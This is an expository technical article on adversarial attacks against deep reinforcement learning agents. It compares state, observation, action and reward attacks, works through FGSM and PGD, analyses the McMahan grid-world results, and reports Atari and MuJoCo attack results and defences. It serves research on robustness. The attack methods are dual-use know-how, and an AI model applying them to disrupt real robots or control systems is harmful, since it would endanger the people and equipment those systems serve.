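# Where to attack a reinforcement learning agent: the environment, the observation or the learned features

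## How a reinforcement learning agent works and where it can be disturbed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. Everything outside the agent, such as a factory floor or a video game, is the environment. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent contains a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which turns raw input such as camera images into actions. Training adjusts the weights, which usually stay fixed afterwards, so the trained agent's behaviour depends on the input the network receives.

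*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a fast way to find tiny changes to a picture that make an image classifier name the wrong object. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to agents playing Atari games. There are more ways to attack an agent than a classifier, because an agent acts repeatedly in a world that the attacker may also be able to change.

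### One step of the loop

As an example, a robot arm has to push a wooden block onto a marked square, with a camera above the table. At time t the environment has a state s_t, which consists of the true positions and speeds of the block and the arm. The agent receives an observation o_t, here one camera image, and has no direct access to s_t.

A single image cannot show which way the block is sliding, so the software assembles an agent state x_t from several observations. Huang and colleagues' Atari agents used the last four frames, each 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. Other agents keep a memory that they update with each new observation. The encoder, the early part of the network, then condenses the input into a shorter vector of learned features, z_t. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) attacked a planning system that reduces a 224 by 224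 pixel image to 192 numbers. The policy π takes the features as input and produces an action a_t, such as a motor command. Physics turns s_t and a_t into the next state s_{t+1}, a reward r_t records how well things went, and the camera takes another picture.

An attacker can change the environment state by sliding the block sideways, which leaves the camera image accurate, or change the dynamics, the rules that produce s_{t+1}, by waxing the table. In simulators, according to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers often implement such attacks as forces or parameter shifts, applied at each step or drawn once per episode. Malicious software on the camera cable changes the observation without moving the block. An attacker with access to the robot's computer can overwrite the stored frames in x_t or the features z_t. A device on the motor line can alter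 the action after the policy has chosen it, so that a turn of 10 degrees becomes 12. Tampering with the reward has no effect on the robot if its weights no longer change.

These intrusions differ in how long their effects last. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) points out that a false observation at one step affects the future only if it changes the action at that step, whereas a change to the dynamics at one step affects everything afterwards. This holds for a policy that reads only the latest observation, as the survey's notation assumes, but it holds less well for one with memory. An altered frame stays in a four-frame stack for four steps, and *CIVA* (2026) focuses on how perturbations accumulate in the recurrent memory of visual agents.

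### Policies, values and partial observability

The standard formal model of the loop is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

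The agent's aim is a large return, the discounted sum of rewards from time t onwards:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Delay therefore lowers the return even when the task still succeeds. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from starting in state s and following policy π, and Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and then following π.

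In a plain Markov decision process, the observation reveals the whole state, so o_t = s_t. A camera image rarely does this. In Murphy's example, a picture of a door could come from many places in a building, each requiring a different action. A partially observable Markov decision process adds a rule O(o | s) for which observations a state produces, and the policy π(a | x) uses the agent state x instead of the environment state. Ahilan (2023), in *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same distinction between the environment state and the state the agent constructs.

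Papers on attacks use the word "state" more loosely. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classes both manipulated observations and manipulated environments as attacks on the "state space". A "state attack" may therefore mean either moving a block in the environment or altering a few pixels in the observation.

### Entry point and attack objective

The entry point is where the attacker changes something. The attack objective is the quantity the attacker tries to raise or lower by doing so, and it can lie much further inside the agent than the entry point. Schott and colleagues list several objectives: driving the policy away from its usual action, driving it towards an action the attacker has picked, lowering the total reward, or bringing the agent to a particular state. An attacker can pursue any of these from more than one entry point.

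The distinction matters most for the learned features, because "attacking the features" can mean at least three different operations. Bhosikar and colleagues change only pixels. They pick the feature vector that would result if an object stood somewhere else, then search for a barely altered image whose features come close to it. Their entry point is therefore an image, and their objective is a distance between feature vectors. An attacker with access to the robot's computer could instead overwrite the memory that holds x_t or z_t, but this threat is less interesting because the same attacker could probably also send motor commands directly.

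An attacker can also alter the agent's weights. Bhosikar and colleagues contrast their method with a backdoor by Riaño and colleagues, in which the victim downloads a model file that the attacker has tampered with, and a trigger in the input later takes control of the agent's actions. That attacker needs access to the supply chain but not to the camera feed before deployment. Attacks on training are otherwise a separate subject, and they affect a finished agent's features only through the weights they produce.

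In attacks with printed patterns, the entry point also differs from the objective, but the two are reversed. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed altered images on an office printer, photographed them with a phone and fed the photographs to a classifier, which still misclassified a large fraction. Someone who lays such a print on the robot's table changes the environment in order to change the observation, without touching the camera's data.

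### What the attacker knows

An attacker's access to an entry point is separate from their knowledge of the victim. Sliding the block requires no knowledge of neural networks, and an attacker with a full copy of the weights may still be unable to reach the camera.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute exactly how each input number affects the output. Researchers often treat this as a worst case, but it is the normal situation for publicly released models. This access can also be partial. The attack by Bhosikar and colleagues requires the encoder's weights but nothing from the planner.

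A black-box attacker, who lacks the victim's weights, can train a surrogate model on the same task. The attacker computes the perturbation on the surrogate and applies it to the victim, hoping that it transfers. Huang and colleagues tested surrogates trained with the same algorithm as the victim and with different ones. The attack weakened as the attacker knew less, but in most of their games even a surrogate trained with a different algorithm lowered the victim's score significantly.

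The other way is query access, the ability to submit inputs to the victim and read its outputs. An attacker can raise and lower each input number slightly and estimate the gradient from the differences in output. According to Schott and colleagues, this takes 2N queries for an input of N numbers, or 56,448 queries to disturb a single decision with the four-frame Atari input. To avoid repeating these queries at every step, attackers can train an attacking agent in advance, with the victim's losses as its reward. This agent needs queries during training but afterwards produces each perturbation in one pass.

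### How large a change is

Attackers who want to stay unnoticed limit how much they change the input. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. For images, it usually caps the change to any single pixel, written ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original input and x′ is the altered one. Every pixel can then change, as long as each change is small. Other limits cap the total change, which lets an attacker make large, conspicuous changes to a few pixels. Huang and colleagues found that the best attack under such a limit in the game Pong was to draw a fake ball.

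Ordinary images store each pixel's brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, while many networks receive it as a decimal from 0 to 1. Dividing by 255 converts the first scale to the second, and multiplying by 255 converts it back.

| Budget on the 0 to 1 scale | Same budget in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26/255 |
| 0.004 | 1/255 |
| 0.01 | 2.6/255 |
| 0.016 | 4/255 |
| 0.031 | 8/255 |

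The top row does not show what access the attacker needs. Huang and colleagues tested perturbation limits as small as 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, and note that the altered and original inputs become indistinguishable as 8-bit images. An ordinary image file cannot preserve such a perturbation, so the attacker has to insert it after the software has converted the picture to decimals. Bhosikar and colleagues instead require every altered pixel to be a valid whole number, so their images can be stored without losing the perturbation.

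### Computing the change

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, of Goodfellow and colleagues needs one calculation:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the network's weights and J is a loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from a reference answer y. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel brightens. The method keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel and moves the pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a classifier, y is the correct label. Because a policy has no such label, Huang and colleagues used the action the policy rated highest as y.

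Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ = 0.50 and x₂ = 0.40. The robot pushes left when the score g = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 0.15 is positive and right when it is negative. The clean image gives g = 0.05, so the robot pushes left. The attacker sets J = −g, whose gradient is (−3, +4). With ε = 0.01, FGSM darkens x₁ to 0.49 and brightens x₂ to 0.41. The score falls to −0.02, so the robot pushes right.

The score shifted by 0.01 × (3 + 4) = 0.07 because both pixel changes moved it in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this accumulation of small changes explains much of the vulnerability. With n inputs and an average weight size m, the shift is ε·m·n, which grows with the size of the image even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Random changes mostly cancel out. If all 28,224 Atari inputs had weights of equal size, random changes of ±ε would typically shift the score by about 168·ε·m,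 compared with 28,224·ε·m when every change moves the score in the same direction. Comparing an attack with random noise of equal or larger size tests for this difference.

Real networks are curved, so the signs computed at the clean image can become wrong partway along. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

x^(k+1) = Π( x^(k) + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x^(k), y)) )

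The projection Π moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the limit. In the two-pixel case with α = 0.004, the image moves to (0.496, 0.404), then to (0.492, 0.408), where the score is already −0.006. The third step would reach (0.488, 0.412), but the projection returns it to (0.49, 0.41). FGSM gives the same result because the score is a linear function of the pixels. To aim for a chosen outcome, the attacker defines a distance from that outcome and takes steps that reduce it. Bhosikar and colleagues use the distance ‖E(o′) − z*‖², where E is the encoder, o′ the altered image and z* the target feature vector. They take 100 steps of size ε/10 from a random starting point, then 20 whole-number steps.

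Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around single images and kept reaching almost the same loss. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. Mądry and colleagues' evidence comes from image classifiers, though, and the most damaging change to one frame need not be the most damaging for an episode. An attacker may gain more by steering the agent towards a state it cannot recover from.

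### Comparing one attack with another

Such different attacks can be compared partly by the access and knowledge they require. Access covers what the attacker must be able to change and how often. Changing a single image before the task begins requires much less access than changing every frame of a live camera. Knowledge covers whether the attacker needs the agent's weights, a surrogate model, the ability to query the agent, or none of these.

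An attack's impact is how much it lowers the agent's return, compared with no attack and preferably also with random disturbance of the same size. Some studies report the share of tasks completed instead. It is hard to give attacks at different entry points equal budgets, because there is no natural way to convert two brightness levels into a centimetre of displacement. Schott and colleagues add that many simulators cannot replay a transition, so researchers measure the size of the change they made rather than how far it moved the next state.

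Attacks at different points leave different traces. A person watching the table will notice a block that jumps but will miss a change of 4/255 in the video feed's pixels. Checking the model file against a trusted copy detects altered weights but not altered pixels, because changing the pixels leaves the file untouched.

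## State, observation and action attacks compared exactly in a grid world

Comparisons between entry points are hard to trust when researchers find each attack by approximate search, because an attack may have a small effect only because the search was poor. In a world with few enough states, researchers can compute the most damaging attack at each entry point exactly. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for this and applies it to a 10 by 10 grid.

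### Four places to interfere in one time step

McMahan and colleagues divide each time step into four sub-steps. In each sub-step, one piece of information passes between the victim and the environment, and an attacker can replace it. A dagger marks the replacement.

1. The environment enters state s_t. A state attack changes this to s_t†, which then determines the observation and, together with the action, the reward and the next state.
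2. The victim receives observation o_t. An observation attack changes this to o_t†, so the victim draws its action from π(a | o_t†), while the environment stays in its true state.
3. The environment receives action a_t. An action attack changes this to a_t†, which determines the reward and the next state.
4. The victim receives reward r_t. A reward attack changes this to r_t† and leaves the next state alone.

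McMahan and colleagues measure the victim's value by the rewards it receives, so a reward attack counts as damage even though the victim's weights stay fixed. The grid experiment does not include reward attacks. When the observation reveals the whole state, as it does in the grid, McMahan and colleagues call an observation attack a perceived-state attack. The attack makes the victim act as if it were in a different cell.

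Real attackers are limited in what they can change, so for each sub-step a feasible set B lists the replacements the attacker may choose from: B(s) for states, B(s, o) for observations, B(s, o, a) for actions and B(s, o, a, r) for rewards. These sets represent physical limits, such as a motor's top speed, and stealth requirements, such as allowing only images that look like the true one. A pixel budget defines one such set. If a set contains only the true value, the attacker cannot change anything at that sub-step.

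This notion of stealth is narrow because the sets depend only on what has happened within the current time step. They can permit a false position at every step even if the reported positions jump back and forth across the grid. They do not capture whether a whole sequence of permitted changes looks statistically suspicious.

### The attacker's own decision process

A victim with fixed weights reacts to each observation with fixed probabilities. To the attacker it is therefore just another part of the world, and the attacker faces a Markov decision process of its own, which McMahan and colleagues call the meta-MDP. It has the following parts:

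- Its states record what has happened so far in the current time step: s, then (s, o), then (s, o, a), then (s, o, a, r).
- Its actions are the replacements in the feasible set for that sub-step.
- Its transitions use one rule at a time. After the attacker picks s†, the observation rule O(o | s†) supplies the observation. After the attacker picks o†, the victim's policy π(a | o†) supplies the action. The reward rule and the transition rule P follow in the same way.
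- Its reward is g(s, a, r†), which the attacker collects once per time step, in the last sub-step. An attacker who only wants to hurt the victim sets g = −r. One who wants the victim to imitate a target policy sets g = 1 whenever the action matches that policy and 0 otherwise.

The discount factor becomes γ^(1/4), because four sub-steps make up one step of the original process.

An optimal policy for the meta-MDP is an optimal attack. The meta-MDP has at most on the order of |S|·|O|·|A|·|R| states, the product of the numbers of environment states, observations, actions and possible rewards. Standard planning algorithms solve a Markov decision process in time polynomial in its size, so an attacker who knows the environment's rules and the victim's policy can compute an optimal attack in polynomial time.

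An attacker who knows neither can learn the attack by running an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the live interaction, also using polynomially many samples. But the attacker has to see the true state, the observation, the action and the reward at each step, over many episodes in which the victim keeps the same policy.

For a grid with deterministic rewards and a deterministic policy, the calculation is short. Let W_h(s) be the reward the victim still collects from step h onwards, starting in cell s, under the worst observation attack. It is 0 after the last step, and earlier values follow by working backwards:

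W_h(s) = min over s† in B(s) of [ r(s, π_h(s†)) + W_{h+1}(s′) ]

Here s′ is the cell the victim reaches from s by taking action π_h(s†). With 100 cells, 20 steps and at most 100 false positions to choose from, the attacker evaluates the bracketed expression no more than 200,000 times. Trying every sequence of 20 false positions would take 100^20, or 10^40, trials.

A polynomial-time attack can still be impractical on images, because its running time is polynomial in the number of possible observations. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, the four-frame Atari input has 256^28,224 possible values. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, point out that learning an observation attack directly can become intractable with images. They instead train an attacker to choose how to shift the victim's action probabilities, and compute the pixel changes separately.

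McMahan and colleagues also extend their result to linear environments, where every probability is an inner product of two feature vectors and the number of states can be very large. If the victim's policy is linear too, the meta-MDP is linear, and its dimension is at most one more than the larger of the environment's and the policy's. Separate sub-steps keep it linear because each transition then involves only the policy or only the transition rule. An earlier formulation by Zhang and colleagues has one attack decision per time step, so it multiplies the two and produces a quadratic expression.

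### The experiment

The victim starts in the top-left cell of the grid and tries to reach the bottom-right cell within 20 steps. It can move left, right, up or down, or stay where it is. It receives a reward of 1 for entering the goal and 1 for each further step it remains there. Some cells contain lava, and entering one reduces the victim's reward by 20.

Without an attacker, the optimal policy earns a return of 3. The shortest route takes nine moves right and nine moves down, so the victim enters the goal on step 18 and collects a reward of 1 on each of steps 18, 19 and 20.

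The attacker wants to minimise this value but can act only in two unmonitored regions, at the top right and bottom left of the grid. There it can make any change its entry point allows. The victim's usual path runs through the top-right region, and after an attack there the victim never reaches the goal. Its values under attack must therefore consist entirely of lava penalties, which gives the last column below.

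| Attack | Victim's value | Lava penalties |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| Observation (perceived state) | −100 | 5 |
| State | 0 | 0 |
| Action | −160 | 8 |

### Why the state attack did so little

The state attack does less damage than expected, since an attacker who can move the victim anywhere seems to have the most power. McMahan and colleagues explain that the attacker can move the victim into lava, but the victim leaves immediately. McMahan (2025) repeats both the figures and the explanation in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*.

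This explanation does not fit the stated reward rule. If being dropped into lava counted as entering it, a single drop would lower the total reward by 20, however quickly the victim left. Goal rewards could not make up for this, since the other 19 steps can add at most 19. A value of 0 therefore suggests that the experiment applied no lava penalty under the state attack.

The most likely reason is that the penalty applies only when the victim's own move ends in lava. The attacker transports the victim into lava before the victim observes anything, and this doesn't count as a move. The victim then observes its new position correctly and steps out without a penalty.

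On this reading, 0 is the lowest value a state attack could have produced. An optimal policy computed by working backwards specifies a good action for every cell, including cells off the usual path. Entering lava is never optimal, because staying put carries no penalty. A state attacker can therefore keep the agent away from the goal but cannot make it choose a bad action. By contrast, an attacker who changes only observations can cause losses only through the agent's own poor actions, as *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) notes.

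A different penalty rule could have reversed the ranking. If the victim were penalized 20 for being transported into lava, the attacker could have put the victim back in lava at every step the victim spent in an unmonitored region, and might well have caused more than the eight penalties of the action attack.

Timing matters as well. McMahan and colleagues mention that a state attack could also come later in the step, after the victim has chosen its action, and they leave this version out for simplicity. Their complexity results hold for both versions, but the value of 0 need not. The difference is whether the policy reads the same cell that its action is carried out from:

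| Attack | Cell the policy reads | Cell the action starts from |
|---|---|---|
| Observation attack | False cell s† | True cell s |
| State attack before the observation | New cell s† | New cell s† |
| State attack after the action choice | Old cell s | New cell s† |

Suppose the victim is in a safe corridor and chooses to move right. If the attacker then shifts it to a cell just left of lava before it moves, the victim steps into the lava and receives a penalty of 20. The early attack in the experiment never creates this mismatch between the cell where the victim chooses its action and the cell where it carries the action out.

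The ranking also depends on the layout and on the feasible sets. If the grid had a walled-off pit with no exit and a reward of −20 per step, a state attacker could put the victim inside, which it could not reach by any sequence of moves. Restricting the action attack can make it the weak one instead. If the attacker may only cancel a move and make the victim stay, the value cannot fall below 0, because neither the policy's own moves nor standing still leads into lava. The observation attack would still reach −100.

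### Why an unrestricted action attack is at least as harmful as an observation attack

In any layout, an action attacker with no restrictions is at least as strong as an observation attacker. It can pick any action directly, whereas an observation attacker can only trigger actions that the policy would choose on some permitted observation.

The argument works backwards through the episode, for a victim that reads only the current observation. Let W^act and W^obs be the victim's remaining reward under the best action attack and the best observation attack. Both are 0 after the last step. Suppose W^act is no larger than W^obs in every state at step h + 1, and write q(a) for the reward of taking action a in state s at step h plus the expected W^obs afterwards. Then, for every permitted false observation o†:

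W^act_h(s) ≤ min_a q(a) ≤ Σ_a π(a | o†) q(a)

The last inequality holds because a minimum is never larger than a weighted average. For the most damaging o†, the right-hand side equals W^obs_h(s), so W^act is also no larger than W^obs at step h, and the same reasoning applies at every earlier step. In cells where neither attacker can act, the victim follows its policy in both cases, so the inequality still holds.

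Sun and colleagues describe the same relationship in terms of policies. Both attacks replace the victim's policy with another one, but an observation attack with a limited budget can produce only some policies, and the victim and the budget determine which ones.

The observation and action attacks do equal damage if, for every harmful action, the attacker can find a permitted observation that triggers it. The gap between −100 and −160 implies that this was not always possible in the grid. A policy heading for the bottom-right corner probably moves up or left in few cells, so an observation attacker who needs one of these moves may have no false position that produces it.

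The argument assumes that both attackers can act at the same moments. It can fail for a victim with memory, because a false observation inside an unmonitored region could still influence the victim's actions after it leaves, when an action attacker can no longer change them. It also fails when the action attack is tightly limited. An attacker who can only change a 10-degree rotation to a 12-degree one may do less harm than one who alters the robot's camera image to make it turn the other way.

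The action attacker also needs to know less than the observation attacker, which has to know or learn how the victim responds to each false observation. If the action attacker can replace every action of the episode, the victim's policy doesn't affect what happens, so the attacker only has to plan in the original environment with the reward reversed.

### Computing a defence

McMahan and colleagues treat defence as a Stackelberg game, in which the victim first commits to a policy and the attacker then plays a best response to it. The victim looks for the policy with the highest value under the worst such response. Training against one known attack would not be enough, because an attacker can switch methods.

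How hard this is to compute depends on whether the attacker can change observations. If it can, finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it in general unless P = NP. This remains true when the victim considers only policies without memory.

The proof turns any partially observable decision process into a defence problem. In the original process, state s always produces the observation o(s). In the defence problem, the victim observes states directly, but the attacker's feasible set is B(s) = {o(s)}, so the only permitted attack is to show o(s) instead of s. The best defence is then the best policy for the original process. Because the attacker has no choices, the difficulty comes entirely from the missing information.

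*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) shows that the original problem is hard. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal memoryless policy for every such process unless P = NP. For policies that use the whole history, the same holds unless P = PSPACE, where PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. These are worst-case results, and Lusena and colleagues stress that fast algorithms come close to the optimum on many individual problems.

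Observation attacks cause other problems for the defender. According to *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024), Zhang and colleagues introduced the state-adversarial decision process to model these attacks and proved that a policy optimal from every starting state may not exist. Learning a defence can also take a very long time. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) constructs a task in which one wrong action moves the victim permanently from a good state to a bad one, and only the final step gives a reward. The attacker always shows the same dummy state, so the victim gets no sign of a mistake until the end and has to search among 2^H action sequences for an episode of H steps, or about a million for 20 steps.

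Without observation attacks, the problem becomes much easier, provided the environment is fully observable. The victim then always knows its true state, even just after a state attack, and the two players move in turn with nothing hidden. For an attacker who can change states and actions and only wants to lower the victim's reward, the victim can compute its best guaranteed value backwards from the last step:

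V_h(s) = max_a min_{a†} [ r(s, a†) + E( min_{s†} V_{h+1}(s†) ) ]

The victim picks an action a, the attacker replaces it with a permitted action a†, the environment produces a next state s′, and the attacker replaces that with a permitted state s†. The expectation E is over s′. Each step has finitely many options, so the calculation takes polynomial time. Randomising would not help the victim, because the attacker sees the chosen action before replacing it.

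McMahan and colleagues prove this for finite episodes, even when the attacker has a goal other than hurting the victim. For endless discounted tasks, they prove it for attackers whose only goal is to hurt the victim, and show that the victim can learn the defence from a polynomial number of samples. If the attacker can also change rewards, both results require a finite set of possible rewards.

A defence that is easy to compute may still protect very little. If the attacker can replace any action with any other at every step, the substituted action a† does not depend on the victim's action a, so all of the victim's policies have the same value. In general, an optimal defence is hard to compute against the observation attack, but in the grid the action attack does more damage.

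The defended victim in the grid takes a different route, through the gap between the two unmonitored regions. It still earns 3 under the strongest attack because the attacker never gets a chance to act. This route also protects the victim from false observations, although the polynomial-time algorithm does not cover them in general.

The defence does not reduce the value here because one of the 18-move routes happens to stay within the monitored cells. A detour of two extra moves would reduce the value to 1, and a detour of four would make the goal unreachable within 20 steps. The defence also requires the victim to know in advance which cells are unmonitored and to move reliably enough not to slip into one.

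## Small changes to the raw observation in Atari games and simulated robots

The grid-world attacker could report any false position, but only while the victim was in certain cells. When the victim reads a camera or other sensors, researchers usually assume instead that the attacker can act at every step but can change each input number only slightly.

Huang and colleagues made the first attacks of this kind on trained agents. They used three algorithms to train agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders). A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates Q(s, a) for every action and takes the action with the highest estimate, while TRPO and A3C adjust the action probabilities directly. For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random starting weights, kept at most three of the best, and averaged the score over ten episodes.

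In many cases, an attacker with full access to the weights could cut the score by at least half using an FGSM perturbation of ε = 0.001. Agents trained with all three algorithms were vulnerable, DQN agents most of all. The attack was stronger when the total change was capped instead of the change per pixel. Under that cap, the same ε allows a total change of about 28 across the 28,224 inputs, enough to turn 28 black pixels fully white.

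Attacks computed on a surrogate did less damage when the attacker knew less. The one exception was perturbations concentrated on a few pixels, which usually worked almost as well when transferred between algorithms as they did with full access. This may be because such perturbations often draw something meaningful, such as a fake ball that probably looks like a ball to any Pong agent.

### A wrong action has to cost something

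An attack on a policy succeeds only if the wrong action lowers later reward, whereas an attack on a classifier needs only a wrong label. If the attacker changes the action at one step from a to a′ and then stops, the expected loss is Q^π(s, a) − Q^π(s, a′), which is close to zero in many states. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from Pong. A perturbation at step 84, when the ball was close to the paddle, made the agent move down instead of up and miss, while one at step 25, when the ball was far away, did not change the reward.

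An attacker can therefore save effort by choosing the right moments. An episode of L steps has 2^L possible sets of attacked steps, too many to search, so Lin and colleagues use a rule of thumb. They compute how strongly the agent prefers its favourite action to its least favourite:

c(s) = max_a π(a | s) − min_a π(a | s)

The attacker perturbs the observation only when c(s) reaches a threshold β. For DQN agents, the attacker first converts the Q-values into probabilities. At each chosen step, the attacker searches for a perturbation that makes the least preferred action the most preferred, changing no pixel by more than about 0.007, or 1.8/255.

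In five Atari games, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the reward as much, on average, as attacking all of them. Lin and colleagues argue that this makes the attack harder to detect. That is plausible, but they measured reward, not detection. The attacker alters fewer frames but still has to read every frame to compute c(s).

They also tried to steer agents to a chosen state. A video prediction model forecast where different action sequences would lead. The attacker picked the sequence ending closest to the target, then perturbed the observations to make the agent take those actions one at a time. In three of the five games, this worked more than 70% of the time for targets up to 40 steps ahead. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the forecasts less accurate. The targets were states that random play had reached, so the result is little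 evidence of how easily an attacker could steer an agent into a particular disaster.

Forcing an agent away from its preferred action can protect it from a worse outcome, even when the attack is well timed. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a grid in which the routes to the best and worst outcomes both pass through the same cell and leave it to the right. An attacker who always disrupts the preferred action pushes the victim off this shared route, so it never reaches the worst outcome. The paper's own attack first trains a separate policy to collect as little reward as possible, then perturbs the victim's observations so that the victim imitates that policy. This brought the score close to the minimum in several Atari games. The attack needs access to the environment for the first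 stage and to the victim's gradients for the second.

### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalised these attacks as the state-adversarial decision process in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. The process allows only the observation attack from the grid world, and the feasible set B(s) contains the false states that the attacker may show the agent when the true state is s. With a budget ε, B(s) contains every state whose numbers each lie within ε of the corresponding numbers in s.

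For a fixed policy, the value under the strongest attacker satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a | ŝ) Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

The policy reads the perturbed observation ŝ, but the transition rule and the reward still use the true state s. The recursion extends the one for the grid-world observation attack to stochastic policies and infinite-horizon discounted tasks. Zhang and colleagues prove that applying it repeatedly converges to the policy's worst-case value.

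Choosing the best policy is harder than evaluating a given one. In an ordinary decision process, some policy is at least as good as every other from every starting state. Such a policy may not exist when an attacker can change the observations. Suppose a robot starts in room A or room B and makes one turn. Turning left earns 1 in room A, turning right earns 1 in room B, and the wrong turn earns 0. The attacker can report either room as the other. Let p_A and p_B be the robot's probabilities of turning left when it sees room A and room B. In room A, the attacker shows whichever room makes a left turn less likely, so V(A) = min(p_A, p_B). In room B, the attacker shows whichever room makes a left turn more likely, so V(B) = 1 − max(p_A, p_B).

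| Policy | Value in A | Value in B |
|---|---|---|
| Turn correctly for the room shown | 0 | 0 |
| Always turn left | 1 | 0 |
| Always turn right | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two values never add up to more than 1, so no policy can match both "always left" in A and "always right" in B, and the defender has to decide which starting room matters more. The policy that was optimal without an attacker is now the worst in the table, and no deterministic policy earns 0.5 in both rooms. Zhang and colleagues prove the corresponding general statements with a three-state example, in which the ordinary optimal policy earns no reward under attack and a random policy earns some.

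### Learning the attack from the victim's losses

As in the grid world, the best attack on a fixed policy solves the attacker's own decision process, with reward −r. In *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Russo and Proutiere (2019) trained attackers for this process with standard reinforcement learning. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the victim's average return was −103 without an attack and −135 under a gradient attack with ε = 0.05. A learned attack lowered it to −163, or to −174 when the attacker also used the victim's gradients to guide exploration.

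The gradient attack does worse because it picks the observation that makes the current action look bad, based on how the victim behaves when nobody interferes. A learned attacker learns from the consequences of its earlier perturbations, so it can set up a failure many steps ahead.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, tested small changes to the observations of simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each observation is a list of 11 to 111 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, rescaled before the attack. The attacker is a neural network that reads the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the software clips to the allowed range. The attacker and the victims both learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm for training policies.

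The table gives average returns over 50 episodes. The "action difference" attack uses gradients to push the action probabilities as far as possible from their clean values. "Robust Sarsa" trains its own estimate of the victim's Q-values and then follows the gradient towards low-value actions.

| Robot and budget | No attack | Random noise | Action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
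| Hopper, 0.075 | 3167 | 2101 | 1410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4472 | 3007 | 2869 | 1336 | 1086 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5687 | 5261 | 1759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 7117 | 5486 | 1836 | 489 | −660 |

On Ant and HalfCheetah, earlier attacks mostly stopped the robot, whereas the learned attacker made it run backwards. On the other two robots, the learned attacker was modestly stronger than Robust Sarsa. The returns reported for these two attacks are the lowest across several attacker settings.

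Like query-based gradient estimation, the learned attack doesn't need the victim's weights, but it does need many practice episodes with the victim and access to the victim's rewards. It is still hard to use on images, because the attacker has to output as many numbers as the victim's observation contains.

In Pong, Russo and Proutiere described the screen with four numbers for the positions of the ball and the two paddles. At each step, their attacker could shift one of these positions by a single pixel in the newest frame. After 500 training episodes, the attacker had reduced the victim's score from perfect to nearly the lowest possible. The attack did not move the real ball, and the altered image contained only valid 8-bit values.

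An agent can be vulnerable without a neural network, as the grid world of McMahan and colleagues already showed. Zhang and colleagues (2021) repeatedly drove a similar agent into a trap by reporting only neighbouring cells to it. Against a fixed attacker, the victim faces a partially observable decision process, so memory can help. A planner that used past observations found a policy with eight internal memory states that avoided almost all of the damage.

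### Smooth policies lose less

If a policy gives similar action probabilities for similar observations, a small perturbation has little to work with. Russo and Proutiere turned this into a bound. Let α be the largest total variation distance between the victim's action probabilities for a true state and for any permitted false one. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so it runs from 0 to 1. If rewards lie between −R and R, then in every state

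V^π − V^attacked ≤ 2α (R + γ‖V^π‖∞) / (1 − γ)

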